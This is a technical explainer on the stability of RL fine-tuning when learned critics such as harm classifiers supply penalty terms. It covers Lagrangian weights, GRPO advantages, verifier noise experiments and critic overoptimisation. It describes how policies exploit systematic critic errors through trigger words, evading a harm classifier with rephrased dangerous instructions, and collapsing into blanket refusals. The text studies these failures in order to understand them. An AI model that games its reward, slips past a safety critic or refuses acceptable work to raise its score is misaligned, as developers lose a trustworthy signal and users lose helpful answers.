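# Stability of reinforcement learning fine-tuning when learned critics supply penalty terms

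## What does it mean for a learned critic to supply a penalty?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is usually a late stage in training a language model. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to make chat assistants more helpful, improve mathematical reasoning, and discourage output that could hurt people.

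Developers often want a model to perform a task well while avoiding some fault, so they combine a task reward with a penalty for the fault. If the fault is excessive length, a fixed rule can supply the penalty. No simple rule captures harmfulness or cheating, so developers train a second model, the learned critic, to detect the fault and subtract its output from the reward. The critic makes mistakes, and these become part of the training signal.

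The running example is a chat model whose developer wants it to give helpful answers without assisting people who mean harm. One model therefore scores each response for helpfulness, and a harm classifier scores it for danger. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built a system much like this around a seven-billion-parameter chat model. They asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness because the two often conflict. For example, refusing to explain how to become a serial killer is safe but unhelpful.

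### The fixed-weight objective

Mathematically, the chat model is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning calls this distribution the policy. Write $R(x,y)$ for the task reward, here helpfulness, and $\psi(x,y)$ for the harm classifier's score, with higher values meaning more harmful. The general name for a trained model that scores responses in this way is a critic. A number $\lambda \geq 0$, the penalty weight, fixes how much one unit of the critic's score costs. Training then aims at

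$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\,\psi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the average runs over prompts from the training set and responses from the policy.

The last term penalises the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy produces more text that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of this penalty, which helps preserve fluent language and limits how far the policy can move to increase a flawed score.

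Developers of large models commonly pick $\lambda$ by hand and keep it fixed for the whole run, according to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026).

### The policy that the objective favours

This objective has an exact solution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives it for a single reward, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove the version with a cost subtracted:

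$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\,\psi(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its net reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the Bayesian interpretation, the reference model is the prior and the exponential factor is the evidence.

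An example with invented numbers shows how strong the scaling can be. Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the reference model chooses among four responses with equal probability, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Response | $R$ | $\psi$ | Probability at $\lambda = 0$ | Probability at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear safety warning | 0.9 | 0.1 | 26.8% | 98.0% |
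| Warning plus instructions for producing the gas | 1.0 | 0.9 | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Vague advice to be careful | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.0 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

With no penalty, the policy mostly gives the instructions, because their helpfulness score is slightly higher. With a penalty weight of 1, it nearly always gives the clear warning, which is what the developer wanted. But if the classifier makes one mistake and scores the clear warning at 0.9, perhaps because the text names toxic gases, the probability of that warning drops from 98% to under 2%, and the probability of the vague advice rises to about 89%.

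An error of size $\delta$ in the critic's score for one response multiplies the odds of that response against any other by $\exp(-\lambda\delta/\beta)$. The effect of the error therefore depends on the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, so weakening the KL penalty without changing $\lambda$ makes the policy more sensitive to the critic's errors. An error that shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the policy, because normalizing the probabilities cancels it.

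The formula describes the best policy among all possible distributions when the critic is fixed and its scores are bounded. Real training searches only the distributions that one network can represent, for a limited number of steps. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also notes that the usual algorithms optimise surrogates that only approximate this objective. The formula is therefore a good guide to the direction in which a penalty pushes the policy, but is much less reliable for predicting where a particular run will end up.

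### From a constraint to a penalty weight

Choosing $\lambda$ directly is awkward. A weight of 1 trades one unit of helpfulness score against one unit of harm score, and neither unit means much by itself. It can be easier to say how much harm is tolerable. The constrained form of the problem does this with a threshold $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\psi] \leq d.$$

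Dai and colleagues started with the requirement that every response score as harmless. They replaced it with a limit on the average score because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee a property of every response. A limit on the average allows some responses to score as harmful. For example, with a classifier that outputs values between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.05, a policy satisfies the constraint even if one response in twenty scores 1 and the other nineteen score 0.

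The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi] - d\big), \qquad \lambda \geq 0.$$

For any given $\lambda$, the Lagrangian turns the constraint into a weighted penalty. The product $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising the Lagrangian over policies is the same problem as maximising the fixed-weight objective, with the same closed-form solution.

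The remaining problem is finding the right weight $\lambda$ for the penalty. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that if some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin, there is a weight $\lambda^{*}$ for which the penalised and constrained problems share a solution. They also warn that an arbitrary weight need not solve the constrained problem. The policy exceeds the threshold if $\lambda$ is too low, and gives up helpfulness that the threshold would have allowed if $\lambda$ is too high.

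Chittepu and colleagues add that under the closed-form policy the expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of the critic's scores among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. Once nearly all responses to a prompt get the same score, increasing $\lambda$ hardly changes the expected cost for that prompt. The weight $\lambda^{*}$ is a shadow price, the gain in the objective per unit of extra permitted cost, and it is zero if the policy trained on reward alone already meets the threshold. The expected cost is an average of the critic's scores, so whether actual harm falls with it depends on the critic.

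Training can also adjust the weight $\lambda$ as it proceeds, raising it when the average score in a batch exceeds the threshold and lowering it otherwise, as Safe RLHF does. A weight adjusted this way is called a multiplier.

### How developers make critics

A threshold on a score makes sense only if the score has a fixed zero, and that depends on how the developer trained the critic.

One common method uses pairs. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the more harmful one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

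$$P(y_1 \text{ more harmful than } y_2) = \sigma\big(\psi(x,y_1) - \psi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the critic to maximize the probability it assigns to the annotators' choices. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. Developers usually train helpfulness reward models the same way, except that annotators choose the better response instead of the more harmful one.

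Pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores leaves the predicted preference probabilities unchanged. Such a shift is harmless for a fixed-weight penalty, as the closed form showed, but it can be a problem for a threshold because every response to some prompts, including refusals, might score above it. Huang and colleagues cancel the shift by requiring the policy to beat the reference model's average safety score by a set margin.

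Absolute labels are the more direct remedy. Here an annotator marks a single response as harmful or harmless, and the developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labels. Dai and colleagues combined the two methods in one cost model. Their annotators called a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and the training loss gained a term $-\log\sigma(s\,\psi)$ for each response, with $s = +1$ for harmful and $s = -1$ for harmless. The extra term pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, so that zero marks the boundary. (Scores of this kind have no fixed range, unlike the 0-to-1 outputs in the table above.)

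A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. These are the numbers the network computes to produce text. The developer records an activation vector $h$ for each of many labelled responses and fits the classifier to them, often a linear one of the form $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. Running a probe takes little compute. The activations may come from the policy or from a separate frozen model. If they come from the policy, training changes the probe's input directly as well as through the text.

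Prompted judges need little or no extra training. The developer gives a general language model written instructions and a response to judge. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split OpenAI's example safety rules into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a response contains a short apology or judgmental language. They turned a grader model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" into a numerical feature for each proposition. They then combined the features in a linear model, fitted its coefficients to synthetic responses in a known order of quality, and added its output to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The design has the same form as $R - \lambda\psi$, except that it uses about twenty small scores per response type, with weights fitted to data. Mean accuracy on hand-labelled examples was about 44% for the smallest grader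 and 94% for the largest, so the choice of grader matters a good deal.

### How scores become updates: PPO and GRPO

A critic's score changes the policy only through the advantage, which is a response's score minus some baseline. The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the change grows with the size of the advantage. The two algorithms that matter most here use different baselines.

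Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the policy's expected return from a prompt and partial response. The advantage is roughly the response's actual return minus that prediction. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. To keep each update small, it removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

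Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value function. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and measures each against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the net reward $R - \lambda\psi$ of response $i$. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the ratio, but usually adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

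If the four responses about cleaning products form one group, their advantages at $\lambda = 0$ are 0.77, 1.05, −0.35 and −1.47, in the order of the table, so the update reinforces the response with the gas instructions most strongly. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantages are 1.57, −0.87, 0.17 and −0.87. The refusal and the response with the gas instructions now have the same advantage because their net rewards happen to be equal. If all four net rewards were equal, every numerator would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

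Much of the reinforcement learning literature uses "critic" to mean PPO's value function, so Girgis and colleagues describe GRPO as "critic-free". A GRPO run with a harm classifier in its reward still has a critic in the sense used here. The value function keeps learning throughout the run to predict the score. A poor value function makes updates noisier or biased, but it doesn't change which responses receive a high score, whereas an error in the harm classifier does.

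### Four things that "unstable" can mean

Researchers call a training run unstable for several quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Oscillation means that the reward, the average penalty or the multiplier keeps rising and falling without settling. It is a risk when the weight and the policy are each updated in response to the other. Huang and colleagues note that methods that alternate between updating the two may not converge, even though the underlying problem is convex.

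A policy collapses when it falls into a narrow or useless behaviour and does not recover within the run. For example, a chat model has collapsed if it refuses every request or gives everyone the same bland paragraph. The training curves may look completely stable afterwards.

Overoptimisation concerns the gap between the score optimised in training and the quality the developer cares about. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a training metric that keeps rising while downstream performance eventually falls. Researchers call the optimised score the proxy reward and measure quality with a more trusted score, the gold reward, which they hold back from training. The proxy's curve can look normal throughout, so a developer without a gold reward can miss the problem entirely.

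The remaining sense of stability is consistency across runs. A random seed determines the random parts of training, such as prompt order and response sampling. If two runs that differ only in their seed end with clearly different policies, say one helpful and one that refuses most medical questions, the procedure is unstable even if each run was smooth.

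## What kinds of error do critics make, and which of them harm training?

A harm classifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts can go wrong in two ways. It can flag an acceptable response, which is a false alarm, or let a harmful one through, which is a miss. The false alarm rate $f$ is the share of acceptable responses that the critic flags. The detection rate $d$ is the share of harmful responses that it flags, so the miss rate is $1-d$. (This $d$ has nothing to do with the cost threshold of the previous section.)

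Most experiments on flawed critics come from a neighbouring field, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The main reward there comes from a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct and typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Error labels such as "false positive" have the opposite meaning in that field, because a positive verdict from a verifier means the response is correct, while one from a harm classifier means it is harmful.

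| What happens | Name for a harm critic | Name for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response gets a good verdict | Miss, rate $1-d$ | False positive |
| A good response gets a bad verdict | False alarm, rate $f$ | False negative |

Verifiers make both errors, but in very different proportions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject roughly 7 to 14% of correct ones on average, often because of formatting. Language models that judge answers tend to err in the other direction. One, tested on a standard set of mathematics problems, passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A developer therefore can't infer the dominant error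 from the type of critic.

### How random errors weaken the signal

A critic's errors are random if every harmful response has the same chance of escaping and every acceptable response has the same chance of a false alarm. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for an acceptable one. The critic's average score is $d$ when $h=1$ and $f$ when $h=0$, which fits into one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[\psi \mid h] = f + (d-f)\,h.$$

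The constant $f$ is the same for every response, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts a baseline. This leaves the true harm indicator multiplied by $J = d - f$, which statisticians call Youden's index. Verifier papers define $J$ as the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which is equivalent because $(1-f)-(1-d) = d-f$. If the critic gives continuous scores, the same result holds with $f$ and $d$ as its average scores on acceptable and harmful responses.

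In the net reward $R-\lambda\psi$, random errors therefore reduce the effective penalty weight, on average, from $\lambda$ to $\lambda J$. A critic that catches 80% of harmful responses and flags 20% of acceptable ones has $J = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. With a weight of 1, this critic discourages harmful responses as strongly, on average, as a perfect critic with a weight of 0.6, but it adds noise.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ implies for GRPO when the flawed verdict is the whole reward. They sorted responses into good and bad and followed the probability $p$ that the policy produces a bad one. In the simplest version of their model,

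$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so $J$ alone sets the direction. If $J$ is above zero, bad responses die out. If it is zero, training has no preferred direction and the policy drifts. If it is below zero, the critic flags good responses more often than bad ones and training makes the policy worse.

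In this model, random errors slow learning but don't change the final policy, provided $J$ is positive and training runs long enough. But with a KL penalty, the pull towards the reference model balances the reward at some intermediate $p$ that depends on $J$, so random errors change the final policy as well as the speed of learning.

The $s(p)$ in the equation comes from group normalisation. Subtracting the group mean leaves a gap of exactly $J$ between the average scores of good and bad responses. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so the gap becomes $J/s$, and the critic's errors also change $s$. Suppose one response in ten is harmful. A perfect critic gives $s = 0.3$ and a gap of 3.3. The critic with $J = 0.6$ flags 26% of responses, which raises $s$ to 0.44 and lowers the gap to 1.4. This is 41% of the perfect critic's gap, rather than the 60% that mean subtraction alone would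 give, because false alarms widen the spread of scores. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects the gradient for known error rates. Its correction is exact if the algorithm only subtracts the mean, but leaves a multiplicative factor when GRPO also divides by $s$, as it usually does.

### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions on a Python programming task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 problems with unit tests, and flipped the test verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. Before fine-tuning, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on its first attempt.

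| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at $J=0$, as predicted. The claim that noise affects only speed has weaker support, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the curves would have ended. They also note that the software gave zero reward to responses over the length limit, which may have deepened the fall at $J=-0.1$.

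The two runs at $J=0.3$ differ by 1.4 points, and Rad and colleagues conclude that accepting wrong programs does more damage than rejecting correct ones. They link this to their convergence rates, but those rates describe the end of training, when wrong answers are rare, and they favour the run that did worse. The factor $J/s$ explains the result better. When 90% of responses are bad, $J/s$ is 1.76 for the verifier that rejects correct answers and 0.68 for the one that accepts wrong answers. When 10% are bad, the two values swap.

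Errors on the more common kind of response therefore damage training more. In the programming experiment, most responses were wrong, so accepting wrong programs was the more damaging error. Most of a chat model's responses are acceptable, at least on ordinary prompts, so false alarms should be more damaging there. The usual advice in verifier papers, to worry most about false positives (bad responses accepted as good), may therefore be wrong for a harm critic with random errors.

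$J$ also does not depend on which errors occur together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests and 16 responses per group. They flipped all the verdicts for a group at once in one setting, and flipped verdicts on individual responses or individual test results in others. At a flip rate of 10%, every setting has $J = 0.8$.

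Flipping whole groups did little harm. Qwen3 8B finished with a validation score of 0.883 with whole-group flips, against 0.884 with clean training. It finished at 0.863 with flips to single responses and 0.852 with flips to single test results. GLM4 9B scored 0.895 with whole-group flips and 0.835 with single-response flips, against 0.884 with clean training. Most of the single-sample settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

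One reason for the difference is that inverting every reward in a group multiplies all its advantages by −1, which reverses the ordering within the group but doesn't scramble it. If this happens with probability 0.1, the average advantage is 0.8 times the clean one. Flipping the rewards of single responses does scramble the ordering, and GRPO then normalises the scrambled scores. Real errors probably fall between these two cases. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review measured a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though shared difficulty may account for some of that.

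Plesner and colleagues then raised the whole-group flip rate for Qwen3 8B. Average scores late in training stayed within one point of clean training at rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, though the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of almost three points. The best score in a run averaged 8 points below clean training at 40% and 30 points below at 50%. Even at 50% the model improved on its starting point, partly because the penalty for failing to produce a code block was never corrupted, so the policy could still learn formatting.

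They also tested all 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates of 5, 15, 30, 40 and 50%. The best score was at least 0.84 in all but two combinations and fell to 0.781 when both rates were 50%. These results can't be used to compare false positives with false negatives, because a simulated false positive gave the whole group full marks and a simulated false negative gave the whole group zero. Both leave the group with no differences to learn from. Apart from the formatting penalty, swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, so any difference between a combination and its swapped counterpart is chance. Each combination also had essentially one run.

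### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Errors are systematic when they depend on some property of the prompt or response, such as a keyword or a format. A policy can learn to write a keyword that triggers a systematic error, but it has no way to trigger random errors. A systematic error is exploitable if it raises the reward and the policy produces the relevant property often enough for training to reinforce it.

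Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into a verifier for sums with several decimal numbers. They used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from a different family, for 500 steps. Because they knew every correct answer, they could track true accuracy alongside the flawed reward. The table gives the percentage of new problems each model solved in one attempt.

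| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

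Random errors mostly delayed learning. False negatives tied to a format did the same, because the models stopped using that format and kept learning. Accepting near misses made learning plateau, because by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed and the groups had no differences left to learn from. The two keywords nominally gave the policy the same freedom but had completely different effects. The models put "Certainly" at the start and still did the arithmetic, whereas with "python" they wrote code that nobody ran and then stated an arbitrary result.

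Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, it is the average true advantage $A^*$ of the responses $S_t$ that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

A positive conditional advantage means that responses containing the trigger tend to be better than average. The experiments tested about 60 three-word trigger phrases, each in its own OLMo run. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the base model's responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt, and true reward fell to 0.02. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. It disappeared before doing damage, and the run ended with a true reward of 0.89. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus even when they were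 fairly rare.

Frequency also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same error had no effect on it.

Collapse was less severe when the trigger worked only part of the time. When the verifier accepted "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower, but the models no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen run started to collapse but began recovering after about step 100. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as well as with a clean verifier. This is probably because correct arithmetic always earns the reward, so once the policy is accurate enough, solving the problem earns more reward on average than using the trigger.

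A low error rate at the start therefore doesn't show that training will go well. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, although all the runs used one arithmetic task with errors the researchers designed.

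Natural errors can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that gave credit for generic opening phrases, after which 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Plesner and colleagues saw a milder case when they replaced unit tests with model judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached a final score of 0.869, close to the clean run. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the judge's own reward kept rising. They did only one run per judge, and the curves don't show what the policy was exploiting, if anything.

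### Why the published results seem to disagree

Some papers conclude that reinforcement learning tolerates bad rewards, and others that bad rewards ruin it. Gupta and Joshi argue that differences in the type of error explain most of the conflict. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions at random. By Gupta and Joshi's account, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Zhu and Kang, who called noisy data destructive, used wrong reference answers drawn from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Unlike random flips, these wrong answers reward mistakes the policy already tends to make.

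Differences in training setup explain other gaps. One study reported losses of up to 30.7 points under random flips, but it used a fixed number of epochs, a KL penalty and no limit on the probability ratio. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test. An apparent collapse at 50% flips was a failure to learn, as expected when $J=0$.

Gupta and Joshi also leave open whether developers should maximise $J$ or favour precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. They cite Plesner and colleagues in support of precision. But in the current version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues say their grid can't establish a preference, which removes much of the evidence for this disagreement.

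I think the synthesis is right about the main point, that an error's structure matters more than its rate. But $J$ still makes wrong predictions that sorting errors by type doesn't fix. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% random flips, where $J = 0.4$ predicts only slower learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, even though they have $J = 0$. This was close to the 29.1 points it gained from correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

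The harm from reward errors seems to depend heavily on what the model already knows. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that noisy rewards can work when a model is already strong on the task and consistently fail when it isn't, as with Llama on mathematics. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the researchers replaced correct answers with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still generalised when almost all the labels were wrong, while Llama models earned high training rewards and did worse on new problems. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains from random rewards unsettled. One explanation is that Qwen saw the benchmark during earlier training, which would make almost any reward look useful.

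The evidence is seriously limited because 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Random error of 30% may be unsafe for other models even though Qwen tolerated it.

### What changes when the critic supplies a penalty

The verifier experiments corrupt the main reward, so their results apply only partly to penalties. The rest of this section is inference from those results and the algebra.

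Verifiers and harm critics differ most in the effect of their misses. A wrong answer that a verifier accepts gets full reward, even if the output is empty. When a harm critic misses a harmful response, the response gets only its task reward, as it would with no penalty. An empty response still gets whatever the helpfulness model gives it, which should be very little. If misses were the critic's only errors, the optimal policy would produce harmful responses no more often than a policy trained without the penalty. Misses alone therefore shouldn't cause the kind of collapse seen with "python", unless the task reward has a similar flaw. But they can make the penalty useless. If the policy learns to phrase dangerous instructions so that the critic doesn't detect them, it gets the full helpfulness reward for them.

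False alarms, by contrast, reduce the reward for acceptable responses, and the reduction grows with the penalty weight. If the errors are random, they lower the expected reward of every acceptable response equally, so the effect cancels out. Random errors are implausible for a harm critic, because a detailed answer about toxic gases contains many things that could trigger the classifier and a refusal contains almost none.

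In the example about cleaning products, the clear warning has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and the refusal 0.1. If the critic never flags the refusal and flags versions of the warning at rate $f$, the refusal has the higher average reward whenever

$$\lambda f > 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8.$$

Refusal improves the reward only if the critic flags more than 80% of good warnings at a weight of 1, but this threshold falls to 20% at a weight of 4. Above the threshold, refusal works much like one of the triggers in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, because it is easy to produce and reliably improves the reward.

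Some systematic false alarms do little damage. The models that lost reward for a LaTeX format dropped the format with almost no downside, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese when the verifier rejected English. A chat model can similarly avoid a word that the critic flags if another word will do. False alarms do damage when the flagged feature is part of what makes the answer good. For example, if the critic penalizes a warning for naming the gases, removing the names leaves the vague advice shown in the previous section's table.

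Errors that cover a whole prompt are less harmful than they look. When a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, the policy learns nothing there. When a harm critic flags every response to a medical question, including refusals, the shift in reward cancels, as before, and the policy learns from helpfulness alone. This is fine for ordinary medical questions but bad for dangerous ones.

There is some direct evidence that penalties on good work can dominate early training, though it doesn't involve learned critics. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 50 automatically generated reward functions for step-by-step reasoning. It attributed the failures to aggressive penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct and dominated the gradient before the policy had found any behaviour that earned a high reward.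 A harm critic with many false alarms could plausibly have the same effect on a model that is still learning to be helpful.

A classifier with fixed parameters gives the same text the same score every time, whereas Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips throughout training, so no particular bad response could reliably escape detection. Suppose a critic has $d=0.8$ and $f=0.2$, the penalty weight is 1, $\beta=0.1$, and harmful and acceptable responses are equally helpful. If the errors were redrawn at every scoring, the closed-form policy would cut the odds of a harmful response by a factor of $e^{6}$, or about 400. With fixed errors, the policy can shift probability onto the harmful responses that the critic misses, so the odds fall only by a factor of 4, the ratio $(1-f)/(1-d)$. Raising the weight further doesn't help. In real training, the policy won't find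 every missed response, but it can find those that share a feature it is able to learn.

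## What happens to a critic's accuracy as the policy is trained against it?

Developers usually test a critic on a fixed set of labelled responses before training begins, but this measures its accuracy only on those responses. During training, the critic scores the policy's responses, and the penalty changes what the policy writes.

The previous section's critic with fixed errors, which catches 80% of harmful responses and flags 20% of acceptable ones, shows how much this can matter. Keep the penalty weight at 1, but suppose that half of the reference model's responses are harmful and that these are slightly more helpful than the rest, by 0.1 on the reward scale. As the KL penalty gets weaker, the closed-form policy changes like this:

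| KL weight $\beta$ | Responses flagged | Responses actually harmful | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 28.1% | 38.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 31.3% | 35.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 40.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 64.9% | under 0.1% |

The critic is the same in every row, but its detection rate falls as the policy shifts toward harmful responses that the critic misses. The harmful share first falls to about 28%. Once the critic can detect almost none of the remaining harmful responses, their small advantage in helpfulness pushes the harmful share above its starting value. The share of flagged responses keeps falling throughout, so a developer who watched only that figure would see steady improvement.

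Harmful responses become rarer as long as $\lambda J$ exceeds their advantage in helpfulness, where $J$ is Youden's index measured on the current policy's responses. Here $J$ starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.1 when $\beta$ is about 0.29, the point at which the harmful share is lowest. Rad and colleagues held error rates fixed in their experiments but note that the rates may drift in practice.

The measured false-alarm rate falls in the same way. At $\beta = 0.25$, the critic flags only 0.5% of the policy's acceptable responses, down from 20%. It would still flag the same acceptable responses as before, but the policy has nearly stopped writing them.

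*CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar problem in robotics. Training with a reward model called Robometer raised the robot's success rate, but on a real robot arm it also nearly tripled the failures in which the robot handled the wrong object. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all the outcomes it competes with, and both successes and wrong-object failures scored above that average. Neither the reward model's overall accuracy nor the rise in successes revealed the problem.

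Training also moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the critic's training data, where nobody has measured the critic's error rate. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the critic might keep rewarding length after it has stopped improving the answers.

A better policy can also be harder for a critic to judge because its mistakes are more plausible. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They caution that this comparison used different generators and that nobody had measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning.

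The choice of test set therefore matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models' accuracy with how much language models improved when trained with them. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with improvement. Accuracy on prompts from the training distribution predicted improvement much better.

Even with the right prompts, a critic's measured accuracy depends on which errors are counted. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the important errors are those that flip the sign of a response's advantage, because the update then reinforces a response it should discourage.

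### Overoptimisation and its scaling law

Measuring overoptimisation requires trusted scores for thousands of new responses, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a six-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

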